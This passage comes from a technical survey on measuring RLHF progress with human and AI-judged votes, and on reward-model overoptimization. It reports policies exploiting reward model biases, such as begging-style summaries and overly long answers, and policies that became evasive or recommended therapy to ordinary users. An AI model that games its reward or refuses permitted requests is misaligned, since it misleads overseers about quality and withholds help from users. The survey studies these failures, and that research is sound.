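With money for 400 votes, a developer can have one person judge each of 400 prompts or five people judge each of 80. Miller's analysis of repeated answers to the same question also applies to repeated votes. With N prompts and K votes on each, the variance of the average is

(B + W/K) / N,

where B is the variation between prompts and W is the variation between votes on the same prompt. Extra votes reduce only the second part. If the total number of votes V = N × K is fixed, the variance becomes (K × B + W) / V, which is smallest when K is 1. For estimating a win rate, the best plan is one vote per prompt, provided that new prompts cost little.

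In Stiennon and colleagues' data, taking the majority of three votes raised agreement with researchers only from 72% to 77%. On the error model above, this would let a developer use about a third fewer prompts, but each prompt would need three votes instead of one, so the total number of votes would double.

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues at Google (2024) tested the choice with real ratings in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*. Professional translators rated the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese translation systems, with three people rating each document. The researchers then simulated many smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings. They measured stability as the probability that a second study would preserve the order of every pair of systems that the first study had found significantly different. Rating n documents once each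 consistently gave more stable rankings than rating n/2 documents twice each.

Riley and colleagues also found that the way raters were assigned had a large effect on stability. For English–German, stability roughly doubled when the same person rated every system's output for a given document, compared with unrestricted assignment. A rater who compares two checkpoints side by side already judges both outputs. If raters instead compare each checkpoint with a baseline, the developer can get the same benefit by giving one person all the comparisons for a prompt. Dividing the work evenly among raters helped in one language pair and hurt in the other, though Riley and colleagues still recommend it.

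In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion. They fitted simulations to seven sets of human ratings and found that even 5 to 10 ratings per item were often too few. When the total number of ratings was fixed, collecting as many as 100 per item could give more reproducible results than rating more items.

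The two studies use different measures. Homan and colleagues score a model by how closely its ratings match the average human rating of each item, so the test needs an accurate average for every item. A win rate depends only on the average over all prompts, where errors on individual prompts largely cancel. The later results of Pandita and colleagues also vary with the measure and the dataset. The cheapest design that reached significance sometimes used one rating per item and sometimes 100.

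Riley and colleagues' evidence is therefore more relevant to comparing checkpoints, although it comes from trained experts evaluating translations. Collecting several votes on each of a few hundred prompts is still worth the cost, because a developer needs them to measure the agreement rate.

### Choosing the best of several noisy checkpoints

Suppose a developer has ten checkpoints that are all exactly as good as the baseline, and raters cast 400 independent votes on each. Each win rate has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. On average, the highest of the ten win rates will be 1.54 standard errors above the true value of 50%, so the best-scoring checkpoint will appear to beat the baseline about 54% of the time. With 100 votes each, it would appear to win about 58% of the time.

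If the checkpoints do differ, the one with the highest win rate is still the best choice on the evidence. But its measured win rate is probably higher than its true win rate, so any estimate of progress that relies on it is probably too high as well. Collecting new votes on the winner, with new prompts, gives an estimate free of this bias.

In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes a small project misled by automatic scoring. Peak scores on 36 questions fell by 7 to 11 points on 500 questions, and the ranking changed. With 36 questions and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 8 points, so picking the best of three to seven equally good checkpoints would produce a drop of this size. Even without human raters, the choice of questions and the randomness of the model's answers were enough to create the false peaks.

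Two copies of the same checkpoint can appear to differ in quality when they are ranked by human votes. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) submitted one checkpoint of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B to Chatbot Arena under two names, without telling the site's operators. One copy was rated 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. The intervals extended about 20 points either way. If these are 95% intervals, the 17-point difference is only about 1.1 standard errors, as one would expect from identical models.

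They also submitted two variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better on different benchmarks. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so some of it may be real. But Singh and colleagues describe the two ratings as the highest and lowest they obtained, so chance is a more plausible explanation than it would be for a single pair chosen in advance.

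A company that can test many variants privately and publish only the best benefits from the same effect. Singh and colleagues, most of whom worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, counted 27 private variants from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4. If 27 equally good variants each had a rating with a standard error of 11 points, the highest rating would be about 22 points too high on average. A developer who tests every checkpoint of a run and reports the highest rating introduces the same bias, even without intending to mislead.

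Developers can also make their tests stricter. Ten checkpoints form 45 pairs, so at the 5% level about two pairs would look significantly different even if all ten were equal. By default, *evalci* tests every pair and adjusts the results, which discourages developers from testing only the pairs that look interesting. One of its methods, Holm's procedure, requires the strongest result to pass a threshold 45 times as strict as the usual 5%. Developers need about twice as many votes to reach 80% power at that threshold. They need fewer votes if they decide in advance on one comparison that matters, such as the newest checkpoint against the one users already have.

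### Adding a model judge to a few human votes

An AI judge can compare thousands of responses for little money, which makes chance error very small. But the judge may consistently favor one checkpoint for reasons that people don't share, and more comparisons don't reduce this bias. Using data from Chatbot Arena, Messing (2026) shows in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the number of comparisons grew, because the intervals narrowed without becoming more accurate.

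A small set of human votes can correct the judge. Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, use a standard statistical method called control variates. The judge compares the two checkpoints' responses to every prompt, and raters vote on a random sample of those prompts. The estimated win rate is

human average − α × (judge's average on the sample − judge's average on all prompts),

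where α is a weight calculated from the votes.

Suppose raters prefer X on 55% of 400 prompts. The judge prefers X on 64% of those 400 but on only 60% of the full 5,000, which suggests that the sample happened to favor X. With α = 0.4, the estimate falls to 55 − 0.4 × 4 = 53.4%. A general bias toward X in the judge would raise both of its averages equally and cancel out.

With the best α, the method reduces the number of human votes needed by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the judge's choices and the raters'. The full reduction requires the judge to cover many more prompts than the raters do. If it covers only twice as many, the reduction is half as large. Prediction-powered inference, a closely related method, starts from the judge's average and corrects it by the judge's average error on the prompts the raters also judged. The original version amounts to setting α to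 1, while later versions choose α from the data.

The savings have been modest. On Chatbot Arena data, Zhou and colleagues saved at most 12.2% of human votes with unmodified judges, including GPT-4. They saved 24.8% with an 8-billion-parameter reward model after training it further on human votes about other models. The largest saving on MT-Bench, a smaller set of comparisons, was 12.6%. For two checkpoints that need 783 votes, a 12.2% saving leaves 687, and a 24.8% saving leaves 589.

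A newer judge doesn't necessarily do much better. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.34% of human votes in an Arena dataset with ties removed. If wins are evenly split, that agreement rate implies a correlation of 0.37, which would reduce the number of human votes needed by about 13%. With α fixed at 1, such a judge would give the estimate about 27% more variance than human votes alone. The study therefore trains a classifier to predict which comparisons the judge and people will agree on.

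Disagreement among raters limits the saving from any judge. A judge's verdict is based only on the prompt and the responses, so it can't account for a particular rater's misreading or unusual tastes. The saving therefore can't exceed the correlation between two raters' votes on the same pair of responses. For evenly split votes, this correlation is 2a − 1, where a is the rate at which two raters agree, so the limit is 46% at 73% agreement and 26% at 63% agreement.

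*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its bias can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. The savings in the paper's experiments were even smaller. This limit matters most to developers of the strongest models, who may not have a judge better than their newest checkpoint.

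The saving also tends to shrink late in a run, when a developer needs the most votes. Using a reward model as the judge would save about 23% at the 74% accuracy that Bai and colleagues measured on their earliest comparisons, but only 12% at the 67% they measured on the latest. If the judge is the same reward model that the policy has learned to exploit during training, its scores may barely correlate with raters' preferences. The human sample keeps the estimate unbiased, but the developer then needs nearly as many votes as without a judge.

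## Experiments in which people compared checkpoints

Developers can learn how far to trust a proxy reward by having raters judge versions of a policy trained to different degrees. Four papers from 2020 to 2023 report such experiments. In some of the experiments, raters came to prefer less trained versions while the proxy reward was still rising.

### Summaries trained under weaker restraint

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimize a policy for high reward model scores before those scores became useless. They trained several summarization policies from the same starting model, using a weaker KL penalty, β, to optimize some of them more. Raters compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones, and the researchers plotted the win rates beside the reward model's predictions.

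Light training improved the summaries. With more optimization, raters preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted. Eventually the reward model's scores were anticorrelated with the raters' preferences, so a developer who chose the highest-scoring of these heavily trained policies would have chosen one of the worst.

The paper lists three policies trained against this reward model. With the penalty coefficient β at 0.10, the policy ended 3.8 nats from the starting model. With β at 0.07 it ended at 9.4, and with 0.05 at 19.0, so halving β increased the distance fivefold. Another policy, trained with a much weaker penalty, reached 250 nats.

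Samples from an overoptimized policy show the kind of summary raters were rejecting. The policy's summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Most of the printed samples follow the same template, in which somebody stubbornly does something despite a reasonable offer and the writer begs for help. The summaries still convey the gist of each post.

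The begging may come from a bias in the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues tested a later version of the same size on posts from a forum where people share embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. When they added "What should I do?" to a human-written summary, the reward model scored the altered version higher about 66% of the time. More than half of the posts in the dataset came from a relationships forum, where people often post to ask for advice. A bias toward such requests would do little harm on ordinary summaries, but a policy could exploit it.

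The reward model was also trained on little text like this. According to the paper's list, it learned from about 47,000 comparisons, of which only about 2,600 included a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. None of the policies that supplied the training data was more than 3.2 nats from its starting model.

The next reward model learned from nearly 18,000 additional comparisons, about 12,000 of which included a summary from one of the three listed policies. A policy of the same size trained against the new reward model ended 18.0 nats from the starting model, and its summaries beat the human-written ones 61% of the time. A distance of 18 nats therefore does not by itself indicate a problem, at least when the reward model has learned from text written by policies at a similar distance.

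Votes on pairs of summaries from a single policy support this. The final 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with raters on 69.7% of pairs written by the starting model and on 62.3% of pairs written by the policy trained against the reward model, at a distance of 14.0 nats from the starting model. Agreement between raters also fell, from 70.8% (±2.6) to 60.4% (±5.9). The reward model still ranked its own policy's summaries about as well as a second rater could, so its lower agreement with raters probably reflects harder comparisons more than exploitation.

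The decline in the original experiment appeared across separate policies, each from its own training run, not over the course of a single run. A single run would probably follow a similar curve, since Gao and colleagues found in simulation that the strength of the penalty made no difference at a given distance.

Stiennon and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling. When the two methods reached the same average proxy reward, raters judged their summaries similar in quality, even though the KL distances differed. This makes proxy reward a better horizontal axis than KL distance for comparing methods. The researchers then used best-of-n sampling, with n up to 2,048, to test ROUGE, an automatic score based on word overlap with a reference summary. Raters' preference peaked sooner and at a much lower level when the researchers selected summaries by ROUGE than when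 they used a reward model.

### Checkpoints in live conversation

Bai and colleagues ran the test they had called rigorous, in which raters compared snapshots from different points in a training run. They followed two 52-billion-parameter policies, one trained to be helpful and harmless and the other only to be helpful. Raters chose the more helpful responses in live conversations, and the researchers fitted Elo ratings to these choices.

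Raters found that both policies improved significantly, but by less than the reward model predicted. The penalty on the policies' KL distance was very weak, with a strength of 0.001. The distance typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty lowered a policy's reward by at most about 0.1 units, or 17 Elo points. Stiennon and colleagues had used penalties 50 to 100 times as strong. The weaker penalty may have been enough for Bai and colleagues because their reward model was much larger and was trained on more comparisons, including some on recent policies.

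General overconfidence doesn't explain the reward model's excessive predictions. Bai and colleagues tested reward models from an earlier stage of the project on held-out comparisons like those in their training data. The models trained only on helpfulness assigned the right probabilities to raters' choices, and those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident. The excess must therefore come from a difference between those comparisons and the snapshot test.

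To find out what it was, the researchers calculated the snapshots' Elo ratings in four ways:

| Measurement | Conversations | Judge | Basis of the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive prediction | Held-out prompts | Reward model | Average score |
| Average score on live conversations | Raters' own | Reward model | Average score |
| Reward model's choices | Raters' own | Reward model | Wins and losses |
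| Raters' votes | Raters' own | Raters | Wins and losses |

Each row differs from the one above it in only one respect, so readers can attribute the change in ratings between the two to that difference.

Switching from held-out prompts to the raters' conversations accounted for a significant part of the gap. The judge was the same, but for the naive prediction a snapshot wrote one response at the end of a conversation that other models had produced, while in the live test the two snapshots wrote every response. The live conversation also continued from whichever response the rater preferred, so a weak snapshot often had to continue a conversation that a stronger one had improved. This could narrow the difference between the two, although Bai and colleagues did not test this.

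Using the reward model's choices instead of its average scores made little difference, which suggests that a handful of extreme scores did not cause the overprediction. If a policy had found a few responses with extremely high scores, these would have raised its average a great deal, but each would have counted as only one win.

The last step compares the reward model's rankings with the raters' votes on the same pairs of responses. Overoptimization would show up here as responses from the policy that the reward model scores higher but people don't prefer. However, the rankings and votes would differ somewhat even if the reward model had no faults.

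Suppose that a newer checkpoint's lead over an older one averages 1 unit of reward, that the lead varies between pairs of responses with a standard deviation of 1.7, and that the reward model gives exactly the right probability for every pair. If the leads follow a normal distribution, the three ways of calculating the gain give different answers:

| Basis of the rating | Win rate for the newer checkpoint | Elo gain |
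|---|---|---|
| Average score | 73% | 174 |
| Reward model's choices | 72% | 166 |
| Raters' votes | 66% | 118 |

The reward model always ranks the higher-scoring response first, but raters sometimes choose the other one, as the reward model correctly predicts. Average scores also exaggerate the gain, because increasing a lead from 3 units to 6 adds a lot to the average but raises the chance of winning only from 95% to nearly 100%. In this example, about a third of the predicted gain disappears without any overoptimization.

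When the reward model predicts a larger gain than the raters' votes show, a developer can therefore look for the cause by scoring the raters' conversations with the reward model, which requires no new votes. If the predicted gain on those conversations falls to about the size of the measured gain, the held-out prompts were a poor guide to live use. If it remains much larger, and the difference is more than variation between pairs can explain, the policy is probably exploiting the reward model.

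The split-data experiments by Bai and colleagues give a rough idea of when such exploitation begins. The reward model used for training and the one held back for testing agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples, after which the training reward model gave higher scores. Larger reward models were more robust than small ones. Because the two reward models can share errors, people might have noticed a problem before the scores diverged.

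### A controlled test of fresh comparisons

Bai and colleagues also used votes on checkpoints to compare two sets of training data. Raters clearly preferred models trained with new comparisons collected each week to earlier models. But the newer models had also trained on about 20% more data and with better settings, so the new comparisons may not have contributed to the improvement.

They therefore trained two new 52-billion-parameter policies only for helpfulness, using the same settings and equal amounts of comparison data but a different reward model for each. One reward model learned from about 44,000 comparisons of responses written by the initial model. The other learned from a mixture of roughly 15,000 of these comparisons, 15,000 involving responses chosen by best-of-n sampling, and 15,000 involving policies from the weekly cycle. Raters compared snapshots from various points in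 the two runs and clearly preferred the policy whose reward model had learned from the mixture.

This result is more convincing because it comes from several checkpoints of each run, not just the two final models. One policy might learn faster or peak sooner, which a developer could not detect from a single pair of checkpoints. With ratings along both runs, a developer can compare the best checkpoint from each.

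The experiment shows that the mixture was better, but not which part of it helped. Both the best-of-n responses and those from trained policies were new, and either could account for the difference. The two runs also used some different training prompts, because each took some from its own set of comparisons. Bai and colleagues also believe their raters probably got better during the project, in which case the newer comparisons may have contained better judgments as well as better responses.

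### Human and simulated raters side by side

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, plotted a curve of human judgments for general instructions and tested whether language models could replace the raters. They started with LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, and trained it on 10,000 instructions paired with good answers. Raters then compared pairs of its responses to another 10,000 instructions. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons and optimized against it with reinforcement learning, best-of-n sampling, and expert iteration, which trains the policy on its own best-of-n responses.

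For each method, they produced models at increasing levels of optimization by training for more steps or drawing more samples. Raters compared these models with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of similar strength, on 805 held-out instructions. As the proxy reward rose, the human win rate rose at first and then fell.

The researchers recruited raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They gave 34 candidates a 25-question test and kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers more than 70% of the time, though the paper elsewhere gives the number of raters as 13. The human votes were fairly cheap. The training comparisons cost $3,000 and each test of a model cost $242, so a curve with ten checkpoints would cost about $2,400.

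Reinforcement learning raised the win rate from 44.3% to 55.1%, a gain of about 75 Elo points. The standard error of each win rate was 1.7 percentage points, so the gain is too large to be due to chance. Best-of-n sampling levelled off early. Raters preferred the reward model's choice from 16 responses to the baseline 51% of the time, and its choice from 1,024 responses 50.7% of the time.

The researchers repeated the whole experiment with two kinds of simulated rater. The simpler one used GPT-4 with a single prompt, and its choices matched those of people about as often as people's choices matched one another. The more elaborate one imitated a group of 13 raters with several language models and prompts. It also reversed a random 25% of the choices in the training data.

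The noisy group reproduced the rise and fall of the human curve. The win rate from the single GPT-4 prompt did not decline, so a developer relying on it would have trained for too long. GPT-4 also rated best-of-1,024 sampling well above reinforcement learning, whereas people preferred reinforcement learning.

Dubois and colleagues think noise is part of the reason for the decline, because inconsistent comparisons produce a worse reward model, which a policy can exploit sooner. An individual human rater's choice differed from the majority about 35% of the time, compared with 43% for the noisy group of simulated raters and 10% for GPT-4. The decline also seemed to appear when they randomly reversed choices without varying the simulated raters.

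Their design allows another explanation, because the same kind of rater supplied the training comparisons and judged the results. GPT-4 might have found no decline because its reward model had fewer errors to exploit. But GPT-4 as a judge might also have shared that reward model's errors and failed to notice them. Human votes on some of the simulation-trained policies help to separate these explanations:

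| Model | Source of training comparisons | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | 44% |
| Reinforcement learning | People | 55% |
| Best-of-16 sampling | People | 51% |
| Reinforcement learning | Single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Reinforcement learning | Noisy simulated group | 43% |

The policy trained on GPT-4's choices had really improved, which supports the view that consistent comparisons make a better reward model. However, human raters judged only one checkpoint of that policy, so its human ratings could still have fallen later in training.

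Simulated raters can find an improvement where people find none. Reinforcement learning on the noisy group's choices raised the win rate from 36.7% to 46.8% when simulated raters judged the results, but people judged what appears to be the same policy to be no better than the starting model. Methods trained and tested in simulation did rank in nearly the same order as when people made the training choices and judged the results, with a rank correlation of 0.98 (0.94 without outside models such as GPT-4). A developer could reasonably use the simulation to choose between training methods, but should still ask people whether a particular checkpoint is an improvement.

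Even the human part of the curve may overstate progress, because these raters tended to prefer long answers and training more than doubled the average response length, from 278 to 637 characters. (The paper gives the second figure in tokens, but its responses could not exceed 300 tokens, so the unit must be characters.) The instructions were also simple and needed only one response, so the experiment could not reveal problems that develop over a conversation.

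### Separate curves for helpfulness and harmlessness

A single win rate can hide a decline in one quality when another improves. Kundu and colleagues avoided this by collecting separate votes on helpfulness and harmlessness throughout training. They were studying constitutional AI, in which a language model replaces human raters for some training comparisons, choosing between responses according to written principles. They wanted to know whether one broad principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", could replace a list of specific ones.

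They trained three policies with 175 billion parameters, all starting from the same partly trained helpful model and using the same prompts. The policies differed only in the comparisons behind their reward models:

- The broad-principle policy used only comparisons that a language model had made under the single principle.
- The combined policy used these and an equal number of human comparisons of helpfulness.
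- The standard policy used the human helpfulness comparisons and a language model's comparisons under a list of principles about harm.

Raters talked with two models at a time, as in the experiments of Bai and colleagues. The raters judged that the combined policy became more helpful and more harmless during training, and ended about as helpful as the standard policy and nearly as harmless. The broad-principle policy became steadily less helpful. It was as harmless as the standard policy after 250 steps, but after 500 steps its harmlessness rating had also dropped.

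The later drop in harmlessness scores came from the instructions to raters. When both responses were harmless, raters had to score the more evasive one lower, and the broad-principle policy had become evasive. For example, when asked how it would protect something essential to its survival, it declined to discuss the question and recommended consulting human experts.

An automatic measure gave the opposite result. Kundu and colleagues scored responses to 64 held-out hostile prompts with a model that predicted harmfulness from 0 to 4. The model was trained on data from people who tried to provoke a language model and then rated how far they had succeeded. On this scale, all three policies became less harmful as training continued, and the broad-principle policy was the least harmful. A refusal to engage counts as safe on this scale, but raters comparing it with another harmless response may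 prefer the other one. Neither measure is wrong, but a developer who used only the automatic one would have kept training a policy that raters liked less as training went on.

This decline has a different cause from the one in the summarization experiment, where the reward model gave high scores to bad summaries. Here, the reward model had no comparisons in which people chose the more helpful response, although half of the training prompts were requests for help. Splitting the comparisons in half and training a second reward model would not have exposed the problem, because both halves would have lacked the same information. Raters noticed because the researchers asked them about helpfulness separately.

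Bai and colleagues had run into a similar problem earlier in their project. Some of their policies overreacted to anything sensitive, such as by recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. When the researchers plotted proxy reward separately for helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, the policy's harmlessness scores were near the top of the range found in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores still had room to rise. They concluded that they had trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

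They traced this partly to how they had collected the data. Raters in the harmlessness task had chosen the more harmful response at each turn to explore the models' weaknesses. The reward model learned what to avoid, but its training data contained few excellent replies to harmful requests, and a flat refusal was an easy way to score well. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

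### How precisely the curves locate a peak

These experiments give good evidence that proxy reward and human preference can diverge, but weaker evidence about exactly when a developer should stop, partly because the models were spaced far apart. If raters had liked the summarization policy at 9.4 nats best, for example, the true peak could have been anywhere between its neighbors at 3.8 and 19.0 nats.

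The number of votes also limits how small a decline the test can detect. With 805 votes per model, as in *AlpacaFarm*, the difference between two win rates has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points if the votes are independent, so a real decline would have to be about 7 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time. Direct comparisons between the two checkpoints would need only about 400 votes to detect the same decline. A developer can use the curve to find a likely peak and then collect more votes on direct comparisons between the checkpoints around it.

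Collecting more votes does not show how much the peak would move if the developer trained the model again. Stiennon and colleagues list one policy per penalty strength, while both Bai and colleagues and Kundu and colleagues followed one run per recipe. Error bars on such curves describe uncertainty about the models that raters tested. Another model trained with the same recipe might learn different habits and peak earlier or later.

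The models are also several generations old, and the tasks were mostly short summaries, simple instructions and general conversation. Larger reward models and regular new comparisons may delay the decline, but stronger policies may be better at finding the reward models' remaining errors, so the old peaks are a poor guide to where a current model would peak. The decline still happens, as the collapse of Reflection's policy in 2026 shows, although human raters might have placed that policy's peak at a different checkpoint than the AI judge did.

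## Experiments with simulated raters: gold and proxy reward curves

Human votes can show that raters have begun to prefer an earlier checkpoint, but it is too expensive to collect enough votes to learn how the point where this happens depends on the reward model or the amount of data. Measuring one win rate to within a percentage point takes about 10,000 votes, and each curve needs many of these measurements. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the raters with a fixed 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth.

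### How the simulation works

This gold model came from the InstructGPT project, where it was trained on human comparisons. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters, trained on human-written answers, generated pairs of responses to the same prompts. The researchers labeled the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They made 100,000 synthetic comparisons this way, kept 10,000 for testing, and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

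Reward scores have no natural zero, so the researchers shifted each reward model's scores to make the starting model's average zero. They also scaled the gold reward so that one unit is one standard deviation of the gold scores.

One riddle from the experiment, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", illustrates the effect of selection with a 12-million-parameter proxy.

| Responses sampled | Response with the highest proxy score | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
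|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy reward never falls as the sample grows, because a larger sample only adds candidates. The gold reward fluctuates on a single question and forms a smooth curve only when averaged over many. The gold model also scored the pothole above the correct answer, the sponge, so even the gold reward measures agreement with one particular model, not correctness.

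According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), the gold model is much larger than most of the proxies because human preferences are too complex for a network of finite size to capture, and a large gold model is similarly too complex for a small proxy. In other respects, the simulation is easier than real life. The gold model's judgments are always consistent, while two human raters often disagree. The gold model and the proxies also belong to the same family of models, so they may share tendencies that people don't have.

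### Two laws and their peaks

Both laws use the square root of KL distance, d = √KL. Bai and colleagues suggest why this is the natural scale. KL distance is zero at the starting model and can't be negative, so a small change to the policy increases it in proportion to the square of the change. The reward increases in proportion to the change itself, because nobody has optimized the starting model for it. Early in training, reward should therefore grow in proportion to d.

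Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward R then bends away from this straight line in one of two ways:

- best-of-n sampling: R = d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, a sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and b sets how fast optimization erodes the gain.

The best-of-n law has stronger support than the reinforcement learning law. The researchers chose it after seeing results for n up to 1,000, about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning law cannot hold near the starting model, because it implies an infinitely steep rise there. The researchers kept it because the alternatives fitted worse, extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant.

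The peak of each curve is where its slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at

d = a / (2b), where R = a² / (4b).

For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b log d − b, so the peak is at

d = exp(a/b − 1), where R = b exp(a/b − 1).

(A caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum best-of-n score, but this is its position.)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a = 0.80 and b = 0.16 for best-of-n sampling. The peak is at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt, and the gold reward there is 1.0. For reinforcement learning, suppose that a = 0.45 and b = 0.15, and that the proxy reward rises by 0.4 for each unit of d:

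| KL distance (nats) | d | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.6 | 0.97 |
| 55 | 7.4 | 3.0 | 1.11 |
| 100 | 10 | 4.0 | 1.05 |
| 225 | 15 | 6.0 | 0.66 |
| 400 | 20 | 8.0 | 0.01 |

The gold reward peaks at 55 nats. By 400 nats it is no higher than the starting model's, although the proxy reward has risen throughout.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models delay the decline. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient a was almost the same for all proxy sizes, while b fell smoothly as size increased. Because b appears inside an exponential, a small reduction has a large effect. In the illustrative case, reducing b from 0.15 to 0.12 moves the peak from 55 to 245 nats and raises the gold reward there from 1.11 to 1.88.

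More comparisons also help, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on new comparisons helped more than repeating the same ones. The proxies' average error on test comparisons, measured as log loss, was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons, where guessing would give 0.693. Four passes reduced it only to 0.684, while a single pass through 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655. Above the threshold, more data raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, though a and b followed a less clear pattern than they did for model size.

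Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold reward at almost the same KL distance and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from training. The experiments covered only these two sizes, so they are weak evidence about much larger policies.

The KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, because the gold reward depended only on the KL distance reached. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

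### Selection on noise and unfamiliar responses

Two mechanisms can make the gold reward fall short of the proxy. The first is selection on noise, in which optimization favors responses that the reward model has overrated by chance. If the errors are normally distributed and independent of quality, the gold reward rises by a fixed fraction of the proxy's gain. This makes the gold curve less steep but cannot make it fall.

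The gold reward can fall when the policy's responses depart from the reward model's training distribution. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may score length itself, and a policy trained against it will keep writing longer answers after the extra length has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn, and hence most of b, to this mechanism. They infer this from the shape of the curves. With normally distributed noise alone, the gold reward would have kept rising, but it eventually fell.

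Heavy-tailed noise could also cause a decline. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers errors that are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not exponentially rare. The highest scores then nearly always come from an enormous error, so selecting for score stops selecting for quality, and the gold reward can drop back to the starting model's level. The paper also proves that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the KL penalty can raise quality without limit, provided that quality has no upper bound.

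They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them. One model's scores for 16,000 chatbot responses were approximately normal. They also searched for text strings with extreme scores. Using the best of these in 1% of responses would have required a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The light-tailed scores make unfamiliar responses the more likely cause of the decline, though they don't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

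The difference matters to a developer deciding what data to collect. More comparisons of the starting model's responses average out noise, but they may not help the reward model score responses that the policy has since learned to write. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves that if a reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, the version that best fits the starting model's responses will generally not be the one that best fits the current policy's, even with unlimited data.

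Their remedy retrains the reward model on the old comparisons, giving a comparison more weight if the current policy is more likely than the starting model to write its two responses. On summarization with a 1-billion-parameter policy, this raised the win rate from 63% to 74%, as measured by a gold model.

The reweighting may have contributed little. The method also measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the starting model, which lets the policy move further. In a separate test, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 68.6% after two rounds and 71.7% after three. Ackermann and colleagues also flattened the weights by raising them to the power 0.001, to stop a few comparisons from dominating, so a comparison that is e¹⁰⁰ times less likely under the new policy would keep about 90% of its weight. Reweighting also can't supply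 judgments about kinds of response that nobody compared.

### Retraining the reward model during the run

New comparisons of the current policy's responses address the problem directly. Gao and colleagues used their law to predict the benefit. Suppose that a developer divides a run of total distance d into k rounds and retrains the reward model before each. If a and b stay the same and distances add up, each round covers d/k and earns (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)). The k rounds together earn

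R = d(a − b log d + b log k),

which is b d log k more than a single round. In the illustrative case, four rounds would raise the gold reward at d = 7.4 from 1.11 to 2.64. The benefit comes entirely from the erosion term. Retraining does nothing about the losses to noise that a already includes.

This prediction cannot hold for every k, because if the developer trained each round to its own peak, k rounds would yield k times as much as one round, and the total would grow without limit as k increased. The researchers say the law must fail when rounds become short enough.

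Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of retraining. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and a gold model with 7 billion supplied the comparisons. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed beyond about 200 nats and eventually fell below the starting model's. In later rounds it stayed positive, and the gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

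Restarting each round from the original starting model, with a reward model trained on all the comparisons so far, worked best. When the researchers instead continued from the last policy of the previous round, the policy did not recover from early overoptimization, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Gao and colleagues' formula does not cover this case because it assumes that every round begins with a and b undamaged by earlier overoptimization. Before training further from a checkpoint, a developer should therefore check that gold reward had not already peaked by that point.

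### Checking with the other half of the data

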